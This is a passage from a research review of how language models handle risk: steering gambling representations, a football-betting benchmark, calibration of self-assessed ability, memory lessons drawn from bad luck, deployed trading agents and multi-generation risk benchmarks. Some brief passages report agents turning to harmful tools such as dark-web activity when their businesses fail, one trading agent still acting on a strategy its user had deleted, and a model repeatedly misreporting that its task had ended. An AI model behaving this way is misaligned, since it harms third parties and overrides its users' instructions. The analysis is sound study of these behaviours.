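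### Readouts in a different game

When the researchers applied a readout from one game to another, R² fell below zero, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. A readout uses whatever accompanies large bets in the text of one game, and the same features can relate differently to bets in another. For LLaMA, the 200 features chosen for one game included only 11 to 28 of those chosen for another. Gemma's lists shared 112 to 135 features, so its readouts must have failed largely because the weights did not carry over.

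The researchers also fitted readouts that distinguish games ending in bankruptcy from games the model chose to stop. They compared readouts from different games by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found values of about 0.04 in magnitude. But Gemma's slot-machine readout transferred well to the wheel, where it would rank a bankrupt game above a stopped one 92% of the time. Two nearly perpendicular readouts can pick up the same information through different numbers. Here that information may simply be the balance, which tends to be low before a bankruptcy in any game.

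A further test supports this suspicion for Gemma. The researchers took the average difference in hidden states between games that ended in bankruptcy and games that the model stopped, found the direction that two of the three types of game shared, and tested it on the third. After they removed the balance from the hidden states, Gemma's shared direction did worse than random directions. LLaMA's ranked the endings correctly 66% of the time on the slot machine and 67% on the wheel, compared with 59% and 57% for random directions, but it was hardly better than random in the investment game. The three types of game therefore share at most a weak direction in LLaMA.

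### Steering the stake

Lee and colleagues built the direction for the steering test from the models' own bets. They calculated how much larger or smaller each bet was than usual for that balance and round. They then averaged the hidden states in the quarter of rounds with the boldest bets and subtracted the average for the quarter with the most cautious ones.

They added this direction in six consecutive layers because an earlier attempt to steer a single layer with the readout had no effect. One unit of steering was 3% of the hidden state's typical size, and they added or subtracted up to three units. They tried each strength on the same 200 decisions. In a separate test, they removed the direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lay along it. The table gives the change in the average bet, in percentage points of the balance.

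| Direction | Gemma, per unit added | Gemma, removed | LLaMA, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the model's own bets | +4.6 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
| Feature-based readout of the bet ratio | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Balance | +0.7 | +4.6 | −0.6 |

Only the direction built from the bets raised bets more than random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it at the strongest setting also raised LLaMA's bets, though that comparison used only five random directions. The readout had no clear effect on either model.

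On Gemma, adding the direction had a somewhat stronger effect after a loss than after a win. All these tests covered single decisions in rounds 2 to 6, so they do not show whether a steered model would go bankrupt more often over a whole game. Stopping apparently counts as a bet of zero, so part of the change in bet size may come from the model quitting more or less often.

It isn't clear what the direction represents. The researchers adjusted for the balance and round number, but not for recent wins or the wording of the prompt. The boldest quarter of rounds probably includes more prompts that told the model to maximise its reward, and perhaps more rounds where the history made a win look likely. Adding the direction could therefore change the model's belief about the odds, or act like an instruction, without changing any taste for risk.

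Results from other games are also evidence against a general taste for risk. Adding Gemma's slot-machine direction made the model take risky gambles less often in the investment game, as the researchers had predicted from the angle between the two games' directions. Seven of ten such predictions across games were correct, one fewer than the eight the researchers had set as a pass mark. All three failures were on the wheel, where Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time. On LLaMA, the directions from the investment game and the wheel moved behaviour the wrong way even in their own games.

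### Why a good predictor may not change the bet

Lee and colleagues conclude that reading risk and setting the stake use different directions, but one of their checks weakens that conclusion. When they fitted the readout to the raw hidden states instead of the features, steering with it did change the average bet, which rose from 3.4% of the balance with two units subtracted to 20.6% with three units added. They did not compare this readout with random directions, but the result suggests that the problem lies in the feature-based fit rather than in readouts in general.

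Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also changed a model's risk-taking with a readout of raw hidden states. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with stated odds, and fitted the readout to the preferences these choices revealed. Adding the readout to the hidden states made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction based on the difference between words for risk and words for safety had little effect.

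The direction in a hidden state that best predicts a bet can be less effective for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 higher before bold bets than before cautious ones, but it also contains random noise. The second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the best prediction because the noise cancels out. But if only the first number affects the bet, lowering the second has no effect. A push of length 1 along the predictor raises the first number by only 0.71, whereas a push of the same length along the average difference between the states before bold and cautious bets raises it by 1. When a hidden state has thousands of numbers, a predictor can consist mostly of weights that cancel noise.

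In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested for this pattern using the truthfulness of statements and the sentiment of reviews. They compared a range of directions between the best predictor and the average difference, with steering strengths set so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and topic, the direction that steered best was closer to the average difference than the direction that predicted best. The direction that Lee and colleagues built from bets is an average difference, so its advantage over their readout may not be specific to gambling.

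The prompt can also produce a correlation between a hidden state and a bet. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes realized gains and losses from those still on paper. A one-standard-deviation increase along this direction was associated with a wager 84 francs higher. After they accounted for the topic, the amounts and other features of the prompts, the difference was 5 francs and could easily be due to chance. Steering the model along the direction did not change the median wager. This result is inconclusive because they steered only one layer, and the same kind of steering hardly changed whether the model called an outcome realized.

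A readout could therefore help to flag risky bets even if steering along it doesn't change them. To show that a direction affects bet size, researchers need to change the model's activity along it and compare the result with that of random changes. Even if the direction does affect bet size, the model may not normally use it to choose its bets.

### What models say about risk and what they choose

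Kocielnik and colleagues steered four small open-weight models and measured their choices and their answers to questionnaires about personality and risky activities. The choices came from the balloon task and the Columbia Card Task, in which a player turns over cards that add points until a loss card ends the round. In both tasks the models committed to a number in advance, so they did not learn from outcomes.

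The effect depended on how the researchers built the direction. Directions from a model's own choices changed its behaviour more than random directions did in all 16 tests, but barely affected the questionnaires. Directions from descriptions of personalities or risk-taking people mostly affected the questionnaires, passing 31 of 40 tests there and none of 40 on behaviour. Directions from task instructions, such as to turn over as many cards as possible, often affected both. But when the researchers removed the parts of these directions related to quantities and wording, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

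Combining two directions in a model's internal activity made its questionnaire answers and its choices move together in 91% of cases. Reversing one of the two made the answers and choices move opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could thus describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk, so its questionnaire answers are poor evidence of how it will bet.

The directions derived from the models' own choices don't clearly represent a taste for risk either. The researchers ranked card boards by how many cards the model would turn over, then compared its hidden states for the high-ranked and low-ranked boards. Boards on which a model turns over many cards probably have better odds, so the direction may partly represent how favourable the board is. The direction also kept only 7% of its effect when the researchers moved it between the card and balloon tasks.

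### Emotion vectors in a simplified Iowa task

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* tests whether an internal trace of an earlier experience can improve a choice. The experiment recorded emotion-related features while Gemma 3 1B read about bad and good journeys, then added them back when the model chose between a blue path, which was always the bad one, and a red path.

The model chose the good path 20% of the time without memory and 22% of the time with the emotion vector alone. A text reminder of the past journeys raised this to 52%, and using the reminder and vector together raised it to 80%. Each figure comes from 40 valid answers.

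The model has only a billion parameters. Before the experiment gave it any memory, it chose blue 65% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording, and it also favoured whichever path came first. The improvement may therefore have come from the vector helping the model overcome these habits. The experiment did not test whether a random vector combined with the reminder would do the same. The vector was also strong enough to disrupt about half of the responses.

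### From small models to larger ones

A model's size can affect whether it learns from rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave two sizes of Llama 3 a game in which two left-or-right choices led to a reward. The version with 70 billion parameters often learned the best route over 30 attempts, while the 8-billion version stayed near chance. In the larger model, the researchers found a feature that tracked the prediction errors of a fitted learning rule, with a correlation of 0.58. Switching that feature off made the model learn worse.

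A small model's internal activity during a gambling game may therefore lack the learning process that a larger model uses. Even Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which are close in size, differed in how many features their games shared and in whether any common direction remained without the balance. The methods should work on larger models, but the particular directions, layers and effect sizes may not carry over.

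No one appears to have published a test of whether steering changes how a current frontier model bets. If a model's weights are private, only its developer can run such a test. A practical next step would be to test the largest open-weight models, ideally by having them play full games and measuring whether steering changes their estimates of the odds as well as their bets.

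## Long runs of betting and trading with tools and memory

In most of the games so far, a model reads a short record and makes one choice at a time. Companies and researchers now also run models as agents, which work through hundreds of steps, write and run code, keep notes and place bets through software. An agent can also lose money by building a bad forecast, by writing a good staking rule and never running it, or by storing a misleading note and following it weeks later. The odds can also change during the task, and when they do, giving recent outcomes more weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

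### A simulated football season

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the model sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and detailed player statistics. It starts with match records going back to 1993 and can write programs to analyse them, but it has no internet access. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, such as running a program or placing a bet, and costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4.

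Odds of 8.0 return £8 for every £1 staked, so a bettor breaks even by winning 12.5% of the time. For the opening match, Burnley against Manchester City, the odds were 8.0 for Burnley, 5.5 for a draw and 1.33 for City. The break-even rates were therefore 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%, which add up to 105.9%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. This margin was generally about 5.3%, so a bettor who knows no more than the bookmaker loses about 5p of every pound staked.

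After each matchday, the model's reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll:

reward = log(bankroll after / bankroll before)

The rewards for a season add up to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. Doubling the bankroll gives a total of 0.69, halving it gives -0.69, and losing 98% of it gives -3.9. Losing everything gives negative infinity, so a player who maximizes this total never risks the whole bankroll. Unlike the targets that the slot-machine prompts told models to set, this goal can't justify very large bets.

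Grady and colleagues required the model to place at least one bet per matchday so that it would work on forecasts instead of sitting out the season. The bankroll was £220, which the paper scales up to £100,000, and a model could bet as little as a penny. A model that lost a penny on every matchday would lose £1.20 in total, or about 0.5% of the bankroll. Each of the five models in the main results lost more than that on average.

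| Model | Average return (%) | Best run (%) | Worst run (%) | Bankrupt runs out of 5 | Average bets | Log loss above the market's | Expert rubric score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9 | +34.1 | −32.9 | 0 | 115 | 0.016 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2 | +21.5 | −44.7 | 0 | 202 | 0.016 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6 | −14.3 | −100 | 1 | 221 | 0.054 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0 | +33.7 | −100 | 3 | 360 | 0.068 | 8.8 |
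| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6 | −77.7 | −100 | 2 | 178 | 0.080 | 12.7 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude could easily be chance. All the runs also cover the same season, so a lucky or unlucky set of results could have affected every model similarly.

Press reports often give different figures because they describe the first release, which had three runs per model. In that version, Claude lost 11% on average, GPT-5.4 lost 13.6% and Gemini lost 43.3%, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun in *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니*. The first release also covered three models that the later paper leaves out of its main results. Jacobs reports in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* that one of them, Grok 4.20, went bankrupt once and failed to finish its other two attempts.

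The averages are consistent with the paper having kept each model's first three runs and added two more. If so, GPT-5.4's added runs were its best and worst, +34.1% and −32.9%, and together they moved it from second place to first. Both of Gemini's added runs must have ended in bankruptcy. Five runs are enough to distinguish Kimi's results from GPT-5.4's, but not to rank the top two models.

Grady and colleagues also compared the models with people and simple strategies. A person with two years' experience of football models spent a week building a strategy that made 5.1% from only 39 bets. A deep learning researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. A well-known statistical model of football scores, published in 1997, lost 15.4%, which was less than three of the five language models lost. Each result covers a single season. By the experienced modeller's own probabilities, the winning strategy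 had a 38% chance of losing money, so its profit is weak evidence of a real advantage over the bookmakers.

### Bad forecasts and bad stakes

A bettor can lose money because the forecasts are wrong or because the amounts staked are wrong given those forecasts. Log loss measures only the forecasts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, so lower is better.

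Differences in log loss can be converted into betting returns. Suppose a bookmaker charges no margin, and a bettor divides the whole bankroll among the possible results in proportion to the bettor's forecast probabilities. If the bettor gave the actual result a probability of *p* and the bookmaker gave it *q*, the bankroll is multiplied by *p*/*q*. The average growth in the logarithm of the bankroll is therefore the bookmaker's log loss minus the bettor's. A 5.3% margin reduces this growth by log 1.053, or 0.052, on each match. To grow the bankroll, the bettor's log loss has to be lower than the bookmaker's by more than that, or the bettor has to bet only on matches where the advantage is large enough.

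All five models had a higher log loss than the market, and Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main reason for the losses. But the table covers only the matches that each model bet on. Those tend to be the matches where it disagreed most with the bookmaker, and when two forecasters disagree, the less accurate one is usually wrong. The gap may be smaller over all matches. In one run, GPT-5.4 compared its forecasts with the final odds and found a log loss of 0.974 for its forecasts and 0.971 for the odds.

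In the opening match of one run, Claude placed a sensible stake on a bad forecast. Its program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, although Burnley had just come up from a lower division and City were the champions. At odds of 8.0, the Kelly formula recommends staking 31.5% of the bankroll. Claude staked a quarter of that, a common precaution against forecast errors, which came to £17 of its £220. With bets on a draw and on few goals, it risked £28 in total and lost it all. The staking rule worked as intended, but it can't correct a probability more than three times the bookmaker's.

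Bad forecasts alone don't bankrupt a bettor. Suppose a player has no advantage and loses an average of 5p per pound staked. It will be down about 6% on average after 115 bets of 1% of its current bankroll, and about 21% after 115 bets of 4%. GPT-5.4 mostly bet between 4% and 8%, so its average loss of 7.9% isn't evidence that it forecast worse than a random guesser. In one run, it found that it couldn't beat the market, and on 60% of matchdays it bet pennies, the right stake for a player with no advantage.

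Many models planned better stakes than they placed. Nearly all the models discussed the Kelly formula, but in seven of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it and never used it when betting. In nine runs the stakes followed no sound rule. In its profitable run, Gemini calculated its stakes from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll. In another run, it put 38% of its bankroll on 13 bets on the second matchday and never recovered.

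The largest gap between plan and bet was an accident. Kimi K2.5 had written a correct function to stake a quarter of the Kelly amount, but as the run grew longer it lost the ability to format its commands and sent the same broken one about 50 times. Kimi was about 16% ahead when a malformed call placed 98% of its bankroll, about £114,000 on the scaled figures, on Burnley against Luton. The bet-to-balance ratio for that match would look like an extreme taste for risk, but the model had chosen neither the bet nor its size. In another run, Kimi did override its own calculation and bet everything on its final match.

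This resembles the knowing-doing gap in the bandit games, but in those games the whole failure happened within one answer. In a long run, the model may have written its plan to a file hundreds of steps earlier, and the failure is often not checking whether its bets follow the plan. In one run, Kimi wrote 39 times that the season had ended when it was still going on.

Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at betting funds to write a 52-point rubric for judging the strategies separately from luck. Strategies earn points for methods such as letting estimates of a team's strength change over time, treating promoted teams differently and staking a fraction of the Kelly amount. No model averaged more than 26.5%, while the experienced human's strategy scored 73.1%. About 8% of runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs with 5 points or fewer. Part of this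 difference is expected because the rubric gives points for careful staking, which reduces the risk of bankruptcy.

When Claude could read the rubric, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers didn't help. Claude could evidently carry out better methods than it chose for itself, but there were only three runs, and it would have done at least as well by betting tiny amounts.

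### When the odds shift

Patience helps on a slot machine with fixed odds, because every spin gives more evidence about the same odds. But a football team's strength changes within a season, and three of the 20 teams in the league are new each year. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league records contained nothing about them. In one run, GLM-5 identified this gap on the first matchday and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. In a Kimi run, the model calculated a 233% advantage in betting on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league, because it used the club's win rate over several decades.

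Claude repeatedly noticed that such forecasts were implausible and followed them anyway. The instructions may be partly to blame, because they gave models a reason to trust a bad program over their own better judgement. Grady and colleagues told models to follow rules instead of intuition, and threatened to ban them from betting and wipe out their bankroll if they didn't. They wanted to stop models from betting on remembered results, since the season was over before the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 did recall that City had beaten Burnley 3–0.

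Runs that kept updating both their forecasts and their strategy lost 11.1% on average. Runs that did some of this lost 49.6%, and runs that did none lost 70.0%. The stronger models updated more, so other differences between models probably explain part of this gap. Of Gemini's five runs, the one that retrained its program every day made 33.7%, and the other four lost 91% on average. But Claude's most profitable run never changed its approach.

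The best models didn't chase their losses. After a series of losses, one Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount. Another lost £28 on the first day, found that its forecasts relied too heavily on how often home teams win, rebuilt them around the bookmakers' odds and ended the season almost level.

### Learning from failed contracts

Football results are noisy evidence of how good a forecast was. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models much clearer feedback about their own ability. In each sequence, a model received nine offers of programming work, one at a time. It estimated its chance of success before deciding whether to accept each offer. It earned $1 for each accepted task it completed and lost $1 for each it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and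 ran 512 sequences per model.

Accepting every offer or declining every offer earns nothing on average. To make money, a model has to pick out the tasks it can do. If it accepts half the offers and succeeds at 60% of those, it earns 10 cents per offer.

Every model was overconfident at the start, and its average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth offer. But many of the larger models began to accept offers much less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth offer, while its estimates fell only a little. Its profits rose, although it did not get better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and earned about nothing.

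Barkan and colleagues interpret the pattern in Claude as a dislike of risk. A risk-neutral player accepts any offer with an estimated chance of success above 50%, so a player who declines offers at 60% or 70% seems to demand extra compensation for the risk. The researchers also report that all the models' decisions roughly fit their stated estimates, and that the poor results came from overconfidence.

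An equally good explanation is that the stated probability isn't the belief behind the decision. A model might learn from three failures to decline more often, yet still write "70%" because it usually gives numbers like that. It would then appear to dislike risk only because its choices were compared with the wrong belief. The fit between decisions and estimates can't rule this out, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. Varying the payment would help. Suppose a model turns down a contract at +$1 and −$1 but takes it at +$2 and −$1. The payment at which it switches shows what chance of success it is acting on, at least if it is risk-neutral.

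Models also get only partial feedback from the contracts, since they never find out whether they could have done the work they declined. Within nine offers, the usual problem was too much optimism, although partial feedback could have made models too pessimistic through the hot stove effect.

More experience within a single task didn't reliably help either. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after each step of longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

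### Lessons written after bad luck

Agents that run for weeks can't keep every past step in their prompt, so many write short lessons to use later. A lesson drawn from one result can mistake luck for a reliable pattern. People make a similar mistake, called outcome bias, when they judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person who made it knew at the time.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether written lessons have this effect on 11 recent models. Each of 256 scenarios involves a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that can do it. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the most important condition, an agent has just used the better tool, which failed by chance. The model writes a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system.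 A new session of the same model then reads the log, the last result and the lesson, and chooses a tool.

One failure should make almost no difference. If a tool has succeeded in 255 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 85.0% to 84.7%. The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had a lesson written after the failure, but only 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, so the failure alone hardly affected them. Unlike the older models in Horowitz and Plonsky's lotteries, they were not simply copying the last winner, though the log also meant they didn't have to work out the success rates.

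The lesson contained no new evidence, so a model that used the log properly would have ignored it. But "worse" may be too strong for some of these choices. In the half of the scenarios where the log stated that failures are independent, the lesson raised the effect by only 4.2 percentage points. It raised the effect by 18.1 points in the other half, where a model might reasonably suspect that the tool had broken and was still broken.

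The results also differed greatly between models. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Opus wrote in one lesson that a single failure "is expected variance". Its lessons named the worse tool in 67% of cases, but its next choice did not change. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons, yet it switched 10.5% of the time.

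The wording of the instructions may explain part of the effect. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model for practical recovery procedures, so the model may write that it should try the other tool if the first one fails. That is good advice during a run, but in three examples that Nakayashiki printed, the model later applied it to the first choice of a new run. This would be a mistake about when the rule applies, not about the odds. The experiment had no condition in which a note recorded only that the tool had failed, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the advice.

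Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the agent say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Good luck led to poor choices much less often than bad luck did. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it next time in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% without.

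Agents can also learn too little from clear failures. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi (2026) had 100 agents work, trade and set prices in a simulated town for up to 26 weeks. A tool for social contact failed 94% to 97% of the time, but the agents did not measurably shift away from it. Deleting their memories had no detectable effect on any outcome Regmi measured, which suggests that the agents made little use of their record of failures.

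An agent can change its behaviour after feedback without having learned anything true. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, gave trading agents real risk reports, meaningless ones or none. Real reports improved some models' returns and made other models' confidence more accurate. Meaningless reports could also make agents more cautious, but without the same benefit.

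### Six months of deployed trading agents

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed thousands of agents on two trading systems that their own company, DX Research Group, had built. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. Only 16.2% made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, which is a lot for an agent that trades often.

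The second system ran from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money and live prices. Its agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and allow leverage. A trader with 5× leverage holds a position worth five times the money they put up, so a 1% fall in price costs them 5% of that money. If losses use up nearly all of it, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

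Users set sliders from 1 to 5 for risk tolerance, trading frequency and other preferences, and could describe a strategy in words. Each extra step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, and agents closely followed any leverage that a user named in the text. The agents took little account of market risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. The typical hourly movement was 0.31% in the calmest group and 1.75% in the most volatile, but the median leverage was 5× in all six. Between the calmest and most volatile groups, the median position rose from $3,500 to $5,000, and the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

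Only 205 positions were liquidated, but they caused 74% of the total losses, before subtracting gains. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading frequency slider at its maximum held 128 of the liquidated positions. These agents held about 11% of all positions, so roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of everyone else's. Agents that followed trends at lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

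Barton and colleagues conclude that the system around the model shaped behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. Their best evidence comes from a list the agents saw of the three assets that had risen most. An asset just inside the list attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as one just outside it. Assets in third and fourth place should otherwise be very similar, so the display probably caused the difference. The agents were choosing from what they saw and failing to explore further. They also favoured assets that had just risen sharply, but these did not keep rising over the next four hours.

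The evidence about the sliders is weaker because users chose their own settings, and a person who picks the highest frequency may also write a bolder strategy. The second system also ran almost entirely on one model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, so it provides little evidence about how much the choice of model matters. The researchers replayed 416 saved decisions with three leading models and found no measurable difference in quality, but a replay of single decisions can't show whether one model would manage risk better over several weeks.

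Asking the agents to reason about the danger didn't seem to help. The prompts required them to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but they did so in only 45% of trades. Of those trades, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues interpret this as a failure to control the agents through prompts. But the agents may have done the calculation mainly for their riskiest trades, so the comparison can't show whether the calculation made those trades safer.

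A fixed rule outside the model that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried was clearly profitable, since an exit rule can limit a loss but can't improve the choice of trade.

The agents' notes also caused problems. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, with a correlation of −0.20. Losing agents may have more to write about, so the correlation doesn't show that taking notes reduces profits.

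### Agents that default to caution

Some users instead find their agents too cautious. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, described a software engineer, Jake Nesler, who built a trading agent with Claude and gave it $100,000 in simulated money. It kept moving towards large, stable companies, and he repeatedly had to push it to take more risk. With his changes, it gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500 index, but at times it was down as much as 22% from its peak. In a separate trial, the agent lost all of the roughly $30 Nesler gave it for prediction markets.

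The newspaper attributes the caution to training on financial advice, which is plausible, but one trader's account isn't enough to test it. Choosing well-known companies may not reflect an attitude to risk, because a model that knows little about a small company has a good reason to avoid it. Caution of this kind is consistent with the 5× leverage in the record of deployed agents, because those agents were following a level of risk that users had set.

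Caution can also reduce a business's profits, because idle money earns nothing. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models run shops in a simulated marketplace. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and only four kept their starting capital in every trial. The weaker models' mistakes included leaving capital unused and selling at too low a margin. The best strategy by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. In Regmi's town, 20 agents each received a gift of 5,000 Nepalese rupees, and much later they still held 96.7% of the money.

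### Businesses that are losing money

In all these tasks, a losing agent can change how much it risks, and with a wider range of tools it can also change what it does. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a NeurIPS position paper, describes experiments in which agents ran small businesses in a simulated economy and often went bankrupt. The researchers report that pressure to recover losses can change which tools the agents choose and how often they use them, and that many of the options open to a struggling agent were harmful, such as activity on the dark web. In December 2026 they repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

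This looks like loss chasing with a larger set of choices, but an agent could have other reasons to switch. Suppose a business has $100 left and closes when that is gone. It can take a gamble that gains $500 with a 30% chance and otherwise loses $500. A business with plenty of money would lose $200 on average by taking it. The failing business can lose only its last $100, so for its owner the gamble is worth $80 on average (0.3 × $500 − 0.7 × $100). A risk-neutral agent would take it even with no wish to win back earlier losses, and if it failed, someone else would bear the other $400 of the loss.

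An agent told only to make money may also turn to a harmful tool because the legal ones have stopped working, just as a bandit player leaves an arm that has stopped giving rewards. To isolate the effect of losses, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same balance, tools and prospects, then tell one that it started with more money than it has now and the other that it started with less. If only the first copy turned to riskier or illegal tools, the reported loss would be the likely cause.

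## Consistency across tasks and model generations

If a language model had a single attitude to risk, a short test with small gambles would predict how it handles a betting account or a business. Most experiments so far can't show whether models are this consistent, because each covers one game and a few models. In 2026, several teams tested the same models on many tasks, and some compared older models with newer ones.

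### Gambles with even odds

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it switches between the two. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. Because the gamble pays 10 tokens on average, a risk-neutral player gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. If it also takes the sure amount at 10, its certainty equivalent is measured as 9.5.

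The full-size GPT models moved towards this value, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Their answers also varied less when the researchers repeated a prompt or changed its format. Among four current models, the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, while those of Claude Opus 5 shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures show that Opus 5 was the least stable.

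Consistency, in this study, means giving similar answers when the task changes more substantially. The newer models did less well here. As the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Bad arithmetic can't explain these changes, because the prompt stated the expected value. Some models' answers also depended on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases.

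Thirteen realistic scenarios changed most models' risk-taking very little, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of them. In one, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If a model doesn't value more autonomy, it has no reason to gamble for it, so this choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a dislike of risk from the value a model places on the payoff.

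They also describe the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as extremely risk-averse because it refused so many questions. But a safety filter produced the refusals, and refusing to answer is not the same as choosing the sure amount. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

### Older and newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues then compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families across 21 conditions. Context changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 conditions, GPT-4o in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and DeepSeek V3 in 5. It changed the choices of their successors in at most one condition, a decision about a teachers' pension fund. The trend is not universal, since Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors on gambles with no context.

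The researchers had two other models classify the written explanations behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value, usually correctly, but then chose based on the scenario instead. The newer models followed the calculation. Among GPT's choices of the option with the higher expected value, the share of explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% to 93%. If these explanations reflect how the models chose, the main change was in how they used the calculation.

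A model can also be stable without maximising expected value, because strictly following any single rule makes its answers stable. When a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, some models chose cautiously regardless of how the researchers worded the question.

None of this involves learning from outcomes, because the odds are always stated and the models never see the result of a gamble. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT models the result of each of 90 gambles, but the even odds were known in advance. GPT-4.1 gambled more than its predecessors and about as often as people. In the fitted formula, its loss aversion was lower, but the risk-aversion estimate did not clearly change across the generations.

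Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. The models may have been cautious because the choices were about investing, and texts about investing contain a lot of advice to limit risk. The pension fund was also the only scenario that made otherwise risk-neutral models cautious. The subject matter may explain the result better than the lack of room for calculation. The models had to choose an investment with a single token, but the prompts stated each investment's expected return, so a risk-neutral player only had to pick the highest.

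### Judging danger and acting on it

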